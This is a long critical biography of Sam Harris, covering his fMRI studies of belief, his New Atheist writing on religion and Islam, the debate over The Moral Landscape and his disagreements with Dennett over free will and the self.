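# Sam Harris: his career from brain research and New Atheism to podcasting about AI risk

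## Education, career and brain research

Sam Harris (born April 9, 1967, in Los Angeles) is an American author and podcast host. He has a philosophy degree from Stanford University and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He became famous with *The End of Faith*, a best-selling attack on religion. It made him one of the leading writers of New Atheism, a movement of the 2000s that openly attacked religious belief, along with Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett and Christopher Hitchens. He later wrote about morality, free will and meditation, and repeatedly discussed the risk of losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on his podcast.

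| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1986 | Leaves Stanford in his second year |
| 1997–2000 | Returns to Stanford and completes a BA in philosophy |
| 2001 | Begins *The End of Faith* right after the September 11 attacks |
| 2004 | Publishes *The End of Faith* |
| 2006 | Publishes *Letter to a Christian Nation* |
| 2007–2008 | First brain-imaging paper on belief |
| 2009 | Second imaging paper, on religious belief; PhD from UCLA |
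| 2010 | Publishes *The Moral Landscape* |
| 2011–2012 | Publishes the essay *Lying* and the short book *Free Will* |
| September 2013 | Starts a podcast called Waking Up, later renamed Making Sense |
| 2014 | Publishes the book *Waking Up* |
| 2015 | Publishes *Islam and the Future of Tolerance* with Maajid Nawaz |
| 2016 | Co-authors an imaging study of political belief |
| September 2018 | Launches the meditation app Waking Up |

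### Stanford and UCLA

Harris started at Stanford as an English major. At 19 he took MDMA (ecstasy) with a college friend, and he told the Washington Post for its 2006 profile *Atheist Evangelist* that the experience changed his view of the role love could play in the world. He dropped out in his second year. He planned to write a novel, according to another 2006 profile, *Oh, Dear God Its Him Again*, but he spent about the next eleven years on spiritual practice instead.

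During those eleven years, he studied meditation with Buddhist and Hindu teachers in India and Nepal and sat long retreats in Massachusetts and in Marin County, California. Sharon Salzberg, one of his American teachers, remembered him for his intensity and for being a generation younger than everyone else in the room.

In 1997 Harris returned to Stanford, this time to study philosophy, and finished the degree in 2000. He then trained in neuroscience at UCLA, where his doctorate took until 2009, partly because he wrote two best sellers in the meantime. He described the books to Time magazine as an "extramural affair" in the culture wars.

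Harris's adviser was Mark Cohen, a professor of psychiatry who, with colleagues at Harvard, ran the first experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging to localize activity in the human brain, according to UCLA Health's *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*. Harris called his thesis *The Moral Landscape: How Science Could Determine Human Values*, and his 2010 book has the same title with "can" in place of "could". However, the experiments he published from Cohen's laboratory were about belief.

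### The belief studies

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity that lags a few seconds behind the neurons. Because a single reading means little, researchers have people do two tasks that differ in one respect, subtract the average signal in one from that in the other, and map where a difference remains.

Before he had data, Harris wrote a statement for Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer broad questions. He said he believed, but could not yet prove, that belief is "a content-independent process". On this view, when the brain really accepts a claim about God, it does so in the same way as it accepts a claim about numbers or penguins. He expected the last step of acceptance to rely on reward circuitry in the frontal lobes. If he was right, he wrote, religious faith would be exposed as "a humble species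 of terrestrial credulity".

The first test appeared online in December 2007 and in the January 2008 issue of the *Annals of Neurology*. In *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007) scanned 14 adults while they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the subjects were seven men and seven women aged 18 to 45. The 360 statements came from seven categories: autobiographical, mathematical, geographical, religious, ethical, semantic and factual. Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* gives examples such as the true sum (2 + 6) + 8 = 16 and the false claim that 62 divides evenly by 9.

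Belief and disbelief differed mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low on the midline at the front of the brain that other researchers had linked to emotion and reward. Disbelief was associated with more signal in the anterior insula, which is involved in pain and disgust. Harris and his co-authors wrote that "false propositions might actually disgust us". Uncertainty was associated with more signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is often active when people face conflicting responses, and less in the caudate, which plays a role in movement.

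Fourteen participants is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Only the mathematical and ethical statements gave clear results when the team analyzed each category separately, according to Time, so the study could not settle the question about religion that Harris cared about most. Certainty was also a confound. Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* that the 2008 team never asked participants how certain they were of their "true" and "false" answers. If people tend to be surer of what they accept than of what they reject, part of the "belief" signal could be a certainty signal.

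The follow-up study was about religion, and Harris told Time beforehand that he expected to find that "belief is belief is belief". *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (Harris, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compared 15 committed Christians with 15 nonbelievers. The researchers wrote the statements for the study in sets of four. One set included the claims that the Biblical God really exists and that he is a myth, along with the same two claims about Santa Claus. The researchers tested candidate statements online, with around 5,000 respondents for each, and kept only those that reliably drew firm belief or firm disbelief.

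Christians and nonbelievers agree about Santa Claus, but they give opposite answers to the religious statements. If both groups nonetheless show the same brain signal when they believe a statement, the wording of the statements cannot be the cause.

Both groups took longer to reject a statement than to accept one (3.95 against 3.70 seconds on average). Religious statements also took longer than ordinary ones (3.99 against 3.66 seconds). In the scans, the ventromedial prefrontal signal was stronger for belief than for disbelief in both groups and for both kinds of statement, as Harris had predicted. The signal in this region often drops below its resting level while people work on a task, and the difference came from a deeper drop during disbelief rather than a surge during belief.

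Brain activity did differ between thinking about religion in general and thinking about ordinary facts. Religious statements produced more signal in regions that researchers associate with emotion, self-representation and mental conflict, while ordinary statements produced more in memory networks on the left side of the brain. This held for believers and nonbelievers together. The finding that religious and ordinary belief are similar therefore concerns only the step at which a person takes a statement to be true.

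One part of the result depends on interpretation. On the religious statements the two groups did differ in some regions. Write N and C for nonbelievers and Christians, and T and F for their answers. The difference between the groups in the belief signal is then

(NT − NF) − (CT − CF) = (NT + CF) − (NF + CT).

On the right-hand side, the first bracket contains every response to a statement that contradicts Christian doctrine, because nonbelievers accept those statements and Christians reject them. The second contains every response to a statement that affirms doctrine. Harris and colleagues interpreted the difference as a shared reaction to "blasphemous" statements, and suggested that nonbelievers may enjoy asserting them and Christians may enjoy rejecting them. They could well be right, but this design cannot separate that explanation from a difference in how the two groups believe religious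 claims. The ventromedial prefrontal finding is better supported, since it held within each group separately.

The sample was also narrow. The researchers enrolled 54 people aged 18 to 30 and kept 30 of them. Seven of those they dropped had given answers in the scanner that did not fit their group; one supposed nonbeliever agreed with 43% of the Christian statements. The team had planned this exclusion in advance and never analyzed the seven scans, so there is little reason to suspect that it picked subjects to get the result. Still, it studied conviction with almost no doubt, and many religious people would not describe their faith that way.

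Harris was by then a famous opponent of religion. The paper lists him under two affiliations, UCLA and The Reason Project, a nonprofit he co-founded and led as chief executive. According to the funding statement, The Reason Project paid for part of the scanner use, recruitment and psychological testing, alongside grants from the National Institutes of Health and several foundations. Harris and colleagues stated that the "other" funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, which could hardly have applied to the foundation Harris ran. They disclosed these ties, but their declaration of no competing interests was generous.

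According to the same paper, Jonas Kaplan of the University of Southern California, joint first author with Harris, performed the experiments. Harris helped to design the study and analyze the data, and he and Kaplan wrote the paper. Ashley Curiel recruited and screened the subjects. Harris's share of the work was substantial, though he did not collect the scans. Imaging researchers commonly divide the work this way.

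Kaplan and Harris worked together again to study why people keep their beliefs when someone argues against them. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016) scanned the brains of 40 strongly liberal people as they read eight political and eight non-political statements that they firmly believed. After reading five counterarguments to each statement, the subjects rated their belief again on a seven-point scale. Belief in the non-political statements (for instance, that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb) fell by an average of 1.28 points, compared with only 0.31 for the political ones.

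Challenges to political beliefs produced more signal in the default mode network, a set of brain regions linked to thinking about oneself and turning attention inward. People who resisted changing their minds tended to have more signal in the amygdala and part of the insula, which are both involved in emotion, but the correlations were modest (about 0.35).

Many of the counterarguments contained exaggerations or falsehoods, which the team added to make them more compelling. One claimed that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when it had fewer. Someone who follows politics may reject such a claim because she knows it is false, rather than because she is closed-minded. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that findings from an all-liberal sample may not apply to conservatives.

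### What the scans can show

All of these studies have a problem that neuroscientists call reverse inference. The researcher sees activity in a brain region that earlier work has tied to some feeling, and concludes that the subject had that feeling. Harris and colleagues raised the problem in 2009, writing that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from brain data alone unless the region is selective for that one state, and that very few regions are. They still offered such interpretations, but as provisional ones.

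Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how weak the inference is. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in lecture slides on the subject, writes it as

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity).

He notes that parts of the insula are active in as many as 20% of imaging studies. Even if disgust always activated such a spot, seeing it active would multiply the probability of disgust by at most 1/0.2, or five. If one task in fifty involved disgust, the chance that this one did would rise to one in ten. So the remark about false propositions disgusting us was a guess, and the 2009 data gave it little support, because the team detected insula activity for disbelief only after loosening its statistical threshold.

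Poldrack's remedy is to test directly how well brain data predict a mental state. Harris helped do this in a 2011 paper with Pamela Douglas, Cohen and another colleague, which compared machine-learning methods for telling belief from disbelief in fMRI scans. Cohen's laboratory continued the work without Harris. Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013), in *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, added electrical recordings from the scalp and tried to predict a person's answer to a given statement. Harris has speculated that work of this kind could lead to a lie detector, but that is still a long way off, because the volunteers in these studies had no reason to hide what they thought.

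The central finding has held up reasonably well. Bruns and colleagues had 27 people judge short statements about themselves, someone close to them and Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, and then rate how certain they were of each answer. The ventromedial prefrontal signal was again higher for belief than for disbelief, again because disbelief lowered it further. An earlier study by the same group found a similar effect for statements about facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition. Uncertainty was associated with activity in a different area, higher up in the medial prefrontal cortex.

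Bruns and colleagues say their study was probably underpowered, and when they analyzed the three kinds of statement separately, the belief effect was significant only for statements about oneself. Their subjects were also more certain of what they accepted (75%) than of what they rejected (70%), so even this study did not fully separate belief from certainty.

Harris conceded to Time that nobody could disprove God's existence with an fMRI scan. He was disputing the idea that faith is a special operation of the brain, and the evidence tends to support him, at least for firmly committed young Christians. The stronger conclusion in his Edge statement, that a common mechanism would expose faith as mere credulity, does not follow, because the same signal accompanies belief in correct arithmetic without discrediting it. The case against the Virgin Birth, or against an arithmetical claim, has to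 come from evidence about the claim itself.

### A neuroscientist by training

Harris trained as a neuroscientist and earned a research doctorate in a leading imaging laboratory. Researchers still build on his early work, and Bruns and colleagues call the 2008 study "seminal". But he did not go on to a conventional scientific career. Since his doctorate he has mostly worked as a writer and broadcaster, and his affiliation on the 2016 paper was his own foundation, by then called Project Reason.

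The degree qualifies him to explain how the brain handles belief and to judge other people's imaging studies. It gives him less standing in moral philosophy, where his formal training is a bachelor's degree, and no special authority on the history or theology of the religions he criticizes. He is also not an AI researcher. His closest published research to the field is the 2011 paper, which used machine learning only as a tool for reading brain scans.

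## The case against religion and for a science of morality

### The End of Faith

Harris wrote *The End of Faith: Religion, Terror, and the Future of Reason* during what he called a period of "collective grief and stupefaction" after September 11, 2001. The book appeared in August 2004 and opens with the last day of a suicide bomber's life.

Harris argues that beliefs lead to actions. Someone who believes a building is on fire will run out of it, whether or not there is a fire, so other people have a stake in whether what that person believes is true. For this reason, people ask each other for evidence in most areas of life. Religious faith is the main exception, he says, because many people think it intolerant to ask a believer for reasons. Ordinary false beliefs eventually meet contrary evidence, but a belief that nobody may question can last for centuries, such as the belief that killing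 unbelievers earns a place in paradise.

More unusually, he also blamed religious moderates in the book. He argued that moderates do not kill for their faith, but they ask others to respect faith as such. That makes it awkward to tell an extremist that his beliefs lack evidence, since the moderates' beliefs lack it too. Harris called moderation "the context in which religious violence can never be adequately opposed."

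Harris often praises Jainism, an Indian religion centered on non-violence, but the example exposes a weakness in his argument. He says Jains too believe some things on insufficient evidence, yet a devout Jain threatens nobody. So a lack of evidence does not make a belief violent, but only removes the usual means of correcting a violent one. That claim is defensible, though more modest than the book's rhetoric suggests.

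The charge against moderates is harder to defend. A believer may listen to a fellow believer who reads the same scripture differently, but will probably not listen to Harris. Harris came close to this point in a conversation with Dawkins, released as the Making Sense episode *Sam Harris Receives the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award* (2026). When an audience member asked how to change deeply held beliefs, he answered that persuasion becomes impossible when the listener already sees the speaker as an enemy.

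The book won the PEN/Martha Albrand Award for First Nonfiction in 2005, and after the paperback came out that October it spent 33 weeks on the New York Times best-seller list. Johann Hari praised it in the Independent as "brave" and "pugilistic". David Boulton, in New Humanist, complained of "startling oversimplifications, exaggerations and elisions". Some atheists disliked the book because Harris recommended meditation in the last part, and Tom Flynn, the editor of Free Inquiry, thought the spiritual language clouded the argument.

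Harris answered his Christian correspondents in the much shorter *Letter to a Christian Nation* (2006). In 2007 he, Dawkins, Dennett and Hitchens recorded a long conversation about religion and became known as the "Four Horsemen" of New Atheism. In a review of Harris's next book (*Book review*, 2010), the philosopher Russell Blackford wrote that if New Atheism was a genuine social movement, Harris deserved much of the credit.

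### The dispute over Islam

In the 2007 conversation Harris asked the other three whether critics of religion had to be evenhanded, and he thought they did not. In *The End of Faith* he had called Islamic doctrine "a unique danger to all of us" and argued that the war on terror was really a war against Islam. He quoted passages of the Koran that call for violence and cited Pew Research Center surveys in which substantial shares of Muslims in several countries said suicide bombing could be justified. He says the harm doctrines cause differs because the doctrines themselves do.

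Critics including the linguist Noam Chomsky and the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Chris Hedges have accused Harris of Islamophobia or bigotry. The dispute reached a wide audience in October 2014, when Harris said on Bill Maher's television show that Islam was "the mother lode of bad ideas" and the actor Ben Affleck called his and Maher's views "gross" and "racist". Harris replied that he criticizes "beliefs and their consequences", not people, and that opponents use the word Islamophobia to shut down the discussion.

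He also says that hostile critics quote him out of context, and in at least one case he has a good point. *The End of Faith* contains a passage on whether a nuclear first strike could be justified against an Islamist regime that had acquired long-range nuclear weapons and could not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) says that Hedges turned this into a call for an immediate strike on the entire Muslim world. The passage is conditional, but a reader can still doubt that belief in martyrdom would make a whole government impossible to deter.

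In another notorious sentence, Harris wrote of some propositions that "it may even be ethical to kill people for believing them". He later explained that he meant cases such as a terrorist whose beliefs commit him to murder. On that reading, he was defending something most people accept. But the danger lies in what the terrorist is about to do, and Harris's original sentence is about belief.

The distinction between ideas and people is sound up to a point, since someone can think a doctrine false and harmful without disliking those who grew up with it. In 2017 Harris opposed President Trump's order restricting entry from several Muslim-majority countries, calling it unethical toward refugees. The charge of bigotry is stronger when he generalizes about a whole religion, as in his 2006 remark that Islam is "all fringe and no center". That claim is partly about Muslims, and it leaves out the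 Muslims he would need as allies.

Harris wrote *Islam and the Future of Tolerance* (2015) with Maajid Nawaz, a British former Islamist turned secular activist. In a mixed review, the Muslim reformer Irshad Manji agreed with Harris that liberals should talk about the religious motives behind Islamist terror. She added that atheists speak out too little about hatred toward Muslims.

Much of this quarrel is about how far doctrine, rather than politics and circumstance, explains violence. In his 2026 award tribute to Harris, Dawkins said that the September 11 hijackers were not evil and that their actions followed directly from their sincere religious beliefs. Chomsky puts much more weight on American foreign policy, and Harris attacked him for it in *The End of Faith* under the heading "leftist unreason".

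Neither Islamic doctrine nor anger at foreign policy is enough to explain the violence alone. Muslims have read the same Koran for centuries while the level of violence rose and fell, so the text cannot explain why an attack happens in one decade and country and not in another. Harris's own survey evidence also suggests that belief is not enough, because far more people tell pollsters that suicide bombing can be justified than ever take part in one. But anger at foreign policy does not explain why a suicide bomber expects a reward in heaven. Doctrine plausibly shapes what angry people do, but it predicts much less well how many angry people there will be. Harris is right that sincere belief is part of the cause, but he has not established the further claim that Islam is a "unique danger."

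### The Moral Landscape

Harris sketched what he called a "science of good and evil" in *The End of Faith* and expanded it into *The Moral Landscape: How Science Can Determine Human Values* (2010). He argued against both religious people who think God dictates morality and secular people who think it is a matter of opinion or culture.

Harris summarizes the argument in his 2011 response. Values exist only where there are conscious minds, since in a universe of rocks nothing could go well or badly for anyone. Morality therefore concerns the well-being of conscious creatures, meaning how well they experience their lives as going. Well-being depends on what happens in brains and in the world, and both obey the laws of nature. So there are facts about which ways of living increase or reduce well-being. People can be mistaken about these facts, and science can in principle discover them.

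The title of *The Moral Landscape* is a metaphor for the space of all possible experience. Peaks stand for the greatest flourishing and valleys for the deepest misery. There may be many peaks, so two societies could live in incompatible ways and both do well. There are also many ways for a society to go wrong, and Harris considers the Taliban an example.

His central example is "the worst possible misery for everyone", a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can, and nothing good comes of it. Harris says that this is bad if the word "bad" means anything. Any other possible world is better, because somebody in it suffers less and nobody suffers more. Whether an action leads toward this state or away from it is a question of fact.

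In his review, the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepted Harris's starting point that universal misery is worse than universal happiness. He thought this was as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice. The example is a good reply to anyone who says that no value judgment can be true.

But very little follows from the misery example about other cases. If three people are each scored from 0, the worst possible misery, to 10, the worst world is (0, 0, 0), and both (9, 9, 1) and (6, 6, 6) are clearly better. The first of these has the higher total, 19 against 18, but its worst-off member scores 1 rather than 6. The misery example fixes the bottom of the scale but gives no way to rank these two worlds.

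Nobody loses in Harris's other persuasive examples either. He imagines a button that would make everyone on earth more creative, compassionate and fulfilled, with no ill effects, and a birthday present for his daughter that would also cure another girl's cancer at no extra cost. Economists call such changes Pareto improvements. They are good according to almost every moral theory, and moral disputes usually start over choices in which someone has to lose.

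The philosopher Derek Parfit showed how awkward the rest of the ranking can become. If only total well-being counts, a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, make a better world than ten billion people at 80 units each, because the totals are 1,000 billion and 800 billion. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, compared such puzzles to Zeno's paradoxes of motion, which never stopped anyone from walking. The comparison is a fair reason not to give up on ethics, but it does not help a government decide whose well-being to trade for whose.

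### The is–ought objection

Most philosophers who reviewed the book had a more basic complaint. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that statements of fact alone do not logically yield statements about what one ought to do. Take a simple argument:

1. This custom causes great suffering and benefits nobody.
2. One ought not to cause great suffering that benefits nobody.
3. So one ought to abandon this custom.

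Scientists can establish line 1, but line 3 does not follow without line 2, which no experiment establishes. Most people accept line 2 anyway, so the argument can be good without being purely scientific.

Kwame Anthony Appiah made this kind of criticism in the New York Times in October 2010. He found Harris interesting when Harris stayed close to neuroscience, but could not see how science had "revealed" that well-being was the right standard. He thought Harris had ended up with something very similar to utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize happiness, and had pushed its familiar problems aside. The biologist Jerry Coyne, another outspoken atheist, shared this suspicion. In *Appiah reviews Harris's The Moral Landscape* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), he asked whether it would be moral to torture one person if that saved hundreds.

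Appiah presented Harris as rejecting Hume's view, which he described as the claim that facts are open to rational investigation and values are not. Butterflies and Wheels' *Is-ought and all that* corrected this account, replying that Hume's point is about logic and that people can still reason about values even if they cannot deduce them from facts. Harris could therefore accept the is–ought gap and still believe in moral truth. Nagel does roughly that, since he thinks some value judgments are simply true and need no physical fact to make them so. Harris rejects this position because he does not want moral truth to sit in a "walled garden" apart from science.

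Harris declined to discuss most academic moral philosophy, partly on the ground that its vocabulary was boring. The writer Kenan Malik objected in New Humanist in 2011, asking readers to imagine a sociologist who wrote about evolution without discussing Darwin because terms like "adaptation" and "speciation" were dull. Harris was claiming to overturn a standard result in moral philosophy, so his readers needed to know what its defenders say, even if the comparison is a little unfair because a popular book doesn't have to survey its field.

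Harris's main reply was that science rests on values too. Scientists value evidence and logical consistency, and they cannot prove by experiment that they should, because any such proof would already rely on both, yet nobody concludes from this that physics is unscientific. Medicine also assumes that health is good, although health is hard to define and cannot be measured in a single unit. Harris writes that a man who can jump only 30 inches is not ill, but a professional basketball player whose jump has fallen from 40 inches to 30 in a month has lost a quarter of his ability and should see a doctor.

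The comparison with health answers the objection that a science of well-being would need an exact measure of it, since psychologists study depression without an exact measure. It is a weaker answer to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who worried that the term was becoming too elastic. Many people reject well-being as the only goal if it means pleasure. Hardly anyone can disagree if it also covers justice, curiosity, honesty and everything else people might care about, but the theory then gives little guidance when those things conflict. The philosopher Simon Blackburn put the difficulty in Harris's own terms, arguing that a contented pleasure-seeker and a person leading an active, virtuous life will have different brain states, but that scans can't show which state is preferable.

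### The essay contest

On August 31, 2013, Harris invited the public to refute the book's central argument in under 1,000 words. The best essay would win $2,000. If an essay changed his mind, it would win $20,000 and he would publicly recant. Blackford, whose review Harris had called the most searching, agreed to judge the contest. It drew 424 entrants.

Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University, won the essay contest. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, Blackford and Born, 2014) contains his essay and the judge's report. Born criticized Harris's comparison between moral values and the values of science. He argued that a commitment to evidence tells physicists how to choose between theories, but not which theory will win. Harris, by contrast, assumes answers to the biggest questions of ethics before any research begins, namely that only well-being is good in itself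 and that one should maximize it. Born also rejected the comparison with medicine, because medicine would make no sense without the aim of promoting health, whereas people can and do study ethics without assuming that well-being is the highest good.

Harris answered that he had settled very little in advance, since the landscape may have countless peaks that nobody has imagined. This misses Born's point, because Harris has already decided that only height on the landscape counts, however many peaks there are.

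Elsewhere in the reply, Harris tried to show that everyone else implicitly agrees with him. He wrote that no one would defend Kant's rules if they reliably made everybody miserable, and that no sane person would call honesty and generosity virtues if they caused nothing but pain. He is probably right, but it follows only that consequences matter in any believable ethics, not that nothing else does. A person can think that a promise binds her even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and still agree that promises would be pointless in a world where keeping them ruined everyone.

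Harris also changed his account of "should". He wrote that "You shouldn't lie" is another way of saying that lying complicates lives, destroys reputations and undermines trust. A con man could accept that description and keep lying. Harris more or less grants this, since he says there need be no imperative to be good, just as there is none to be sane. His position is consistent, but it avoids the is–ought gap by giving up the "ought". Many readers had expected from the subtitle that he would derive it.

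Harris answers that people like the con man do not know what they are missing. In his 2011 response, he imagined a utopia where a few inhabitants still enjoy cruelty, until a painless "firmware update" to their brains removes the taste for it and they see that they were wrong. But an update could also make kind people cruel and leave them glad of the change. Harris would say that this second update makes life worse overall, which is true by his own standard, but the story was supposed to help establish that standard.

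The words "for everyone" contain a further assumption. *Can Science Justify Universal Human Rights?*, another contest entry, asked how science could show that flourishing should be open to all, not only a privileged few. A biologist can find out what makes a slave owner and a slave thrive, but the judgment that both count equally does not come from biology. Harris thinks that the best world for him is very likely close to the best world for everybody, since happy and creative neighbors are good to have. That is often true, and it gives selfish people a reason to cooperate, though a much weaker one if their wealth depends on other people's misery.

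Harris did not recant. In *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014), Coyne believed that Harris had paid the $2,000 but not the $20,000, and thought Harris had defended himself well. Harris conceded that the book's subtitle had become "an albatross". He explained that he used "science" to mean all justified belief about reality, including what a plumber learns by testing a pipe for leaks, and that readers could use another word if they preferred.

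That concession mostly resolves the dispute over the word "science." The remaining claim is that moral questions have true answers and that facts about suffering and flourishing bear on nearly all of them. This is plausible, and it is useful against people who would excuse a cruel custom because it belongs to another culture. But Harris still has to assume that well-being is the only thing of value, and he defends that premise with thought experiments and appeals to intuition, as moral philosophers do.

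### The 2026 Richard Dawkins Award

Harris returned to the subject when the Center for Inquiry, an American nonprofit that promotes science and secularism, gave him its Richard Dawkins Award. The online event took place on April 18, 2026, according to the invitation, *Register to Watch the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award Presentation to Sam Harris* (2026). Dawkins said Harris had gone out on a limb with his book on morality and asked him to explain.

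This time Harris called the is–ought distinction itself "a linguistic trick" like Zeno's paradoxes. Zeno argued that an arrow can never reach its target, because it must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Mathematicians eventually explained how infinitely many steps can add up to a finite distance:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Harris has not offered a comparable solution to Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Instead, he asked where else anyone could look for guidance if knowing everything about the universe would not tell us how to live in it. Born would look to philosophical argument and Blackford to the things people already care about, neither of which requires information from outside the universe.

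Harris otherwise repeated points he had made in 2014. He described morality as a navigation problem in the space of possible experiences, and suggested that the emphasis on obligation is probably a legacy of Abrahamic religion. But he claimed less for science than he had on the cover of his 2010 book, where the claim had drawn criticism. He now said that "not only science" but probably "a larger concept of rationality" can help settle which answers are right and wrong.

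Dawkins said he thought he agreed, and suggested that evolution might help explain suffering, because pain warns an animal not to repeat something that could kill it. Harris replied that evolution can't always explain well-being. He gave the example of an AI system that became conscious without its makers knowing. Its pain would have served no evolutionary purpose, but the engineers could still have accidentally built a hell and put someone in it.

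## Free will, meditation and the move to podcasting

In *Free Will* (2012), Harris argued that people are not the conscious source of their thoughts and choices. In *Waking Up* (2014), he argued that the feeling of being a self inside one's head is an illusion, and that meditation can reveal this without religious belief. The two claims are connected because most people imagine that the self makes their choices.

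### Free Will

Harris's book *Free Will* opens with a crime from July 2007, when two burglars broke into a house in Cheshire, Connecticut, and killed a woman and her two daughters. Harris writes that if he traded places with one of the killers, "atom for atom", he would be that man and would have acted the same way. He concludes that luck is decisive, because nobody picks their genes or childhood, and even someone who believes in souls can't take credit for having been given a decent one.

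His general argument is a dilemma:

1. A choice results from prior causes, from chance, or from a mixture of the two.
2. Nobody is responsible for a choice that prior causes produced, because those causes lead back to things the person did not choose.
3. Nobody is responsible for a choice that chance produced, because nobody controls chance.
4. So nobody is responsible for any choice in the way that free will requires.

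Harris thinks people can also see for themselves that the conscious mind only witnesses decisions. He asks listeners to think of any city and watch the choice as it happens. According to the transcription on the website Sloww, he first points out that they could not have picked a city whose name they don't know. Nor could they have picked one they know well, such as Cairo, if it did not come to mind, which leaves only the two or three that did. Suppose a listener wavers between Paris and Tokyo and settles on Tokyo because he ate Japanese food last night. He still cannot say why the memory pushed him toward Tokyo, when it could just as easily have made him want a change. Harris presented his full argument again in episode 241 of *Making Sense* (2021), using films instead of cities. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* criticizes his position but calls the exercise excellent.

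The exercise does show that thoughts arrive unchosen. But no mind could choose a thought before it arrives, because choosing it would require already thinking it. Picking a city also has nothing at stake. Harris says the same thing happens when he weighs reasons for inviting one podcast guest over another, because the deciding thought still just appears. But someone choosing the cheaper of two mortgages would switch if the prices changed. Her choice responds to reasons, which is a kind of control even if she can't observe the process.

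### Dennett's objection

Dennett, Harris's ally in New Atheism, defended control of roughly this kind. He was a compatibilist, someone who holds that people can have free will even if prior causes determine everything they do. In *Reflections on "Free Will"*, Dennett (2014) agreed that the popular notion was incoherent and praised Harris for explaining why. But he called the book "a veritable museum of mistakes" because Harris had ignored the improved notion that philosophers put in its place. Dennett added that when people learned that the sun does not circle the earth, they did not decide that there was no sun. In a 2009 survey, 59% of philosophers were compatibilists, and only 12% shared Harris's general position.

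Dennett's most important point was about the words "could have done otherwise". Harris had written that the Cheshire killers were free only if they could have held back with the universe in exactly the same state. Dennett replied that nobody tests an ability that way. If a golfer misses a short putt and then sinks nine out of ten like it, people conclude that he could have made the first one, although the wind and the grass were slightly different each time. A car traveling at 60 miles per hour can go 80, but not with the driver's foot where it is. Likewise, some people can respond to demands and others cannot, whether or not determinism is true.

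In his reply, *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) accused compatibilists of changing the subject. He imagined a world where nearly everyone believes in Atlantis, and a philosopher tells them it is real because it is Sicily. But those people cared about an advanced civilization that vanished under the sea, and that didn't happen in Sicily. Harris granted that the golfer has the general ability to make the putt, but argued that with every atom in the same place he would miss it "a trillion times in a row". If the golfer missed because he didn't try hard enough, Harris argued, he could not have tried harder either.

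What people ordinarily mean by free will is partly an empirical question. Dennett cited a 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which 60 to 80% of participants gave answers that fit compatibilism. Harris replied that many participants had probably not understood determinism, a concern the researchers had also raised. This weakens Dennett's evidence but does not show that Harris is right about what most people believe.

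Much of the dispute between Harris and Dennett was over the meaning of "free will." Both thought that people can learn, plan and change, and that society may lock up dangerous criminals. They disagreed more seriously about whether people can deserve punishment. Harris thinks holding people responsible makes sense only for its effects, so he would have no reason to punish a murderer who will never kill again if the punishment would stay secret and deter nobody. Anyone who feels that the murderer still deserves it disagrees with Harris about more than the meaning of a term. Dennett rejected the idea of guilt in the eyes of God, but he defended a responsibility that "justifies both praise and blame, reward and punishment."

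Some philosophers side with Harris. Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, accepts that people in a determined world would still shape and control their actions in robust ways, but denies that this gives them free will. Dennett was right that people who can respond to reasons still differ from people who can't, even if Harris's argument holds, and Harris never denied it. But Harris is right that this difference isn't enough to justify making someone suffer for its own sake.

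He also says that giving up belief in free will makes hatred irrational "while leaving love unscathed". That is true of love that means wishing someone well, which nobody has to earn. It is harder to see how gratitude or admiration would still be rational, because a kind person did not choose the causes of her kindness either.

### Waking Up

In his reply to Dennett, Harris mentioned that he would say the same about the self, the subject of his next book. He told an interviewer in Phawker's *SURRENDER TO THE VOID* that a whole person, body and mind together, is perfectly real. But he calls the feeling of "I" an illusion, meaning the sense of being a subject behind the eyes who thinks the thoughts and owns the body.

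Harris (2014) argues that the brain has no place for such an ego, but his main evidence comes from introspection. In passages quoted in The Marginalian's *Sam Harris on the Paradox of Meditation* (2014), he writes that a person who looks for the owner of their experience will not find one, either among particular sensations and thoughts or in experience as a whole. He adds that the feeling of being a self disappears when the person clearly notices this absence.

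Harris compares most spiritual practice to looking for one's reflection in a window by studying the trees outside, where it can't be found. He trained under the Burmese teacher Sayadaw U Pandita, whose students work toward a distant goal, and came to think that this striving strengthened the sense of being a self with something to attain. He prefers Dzogchen, a Tibetan Buddhist practice in which a teacher tries to point out directly the absence of a self in ordinary awareness. He admits that most people are too distracted to see this at first and have to start with something else.

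Harris separates all this from religion by arguing that Christians, Muslims and Hindus have the same kinds of experience, including bliss and boundless love, even though their doctrines contradict one another. The experiences therefore can't be evidence for any one of those doctrines. He tells readers to accept nothing on faith and to test his claims in "the laboratory of your own life."

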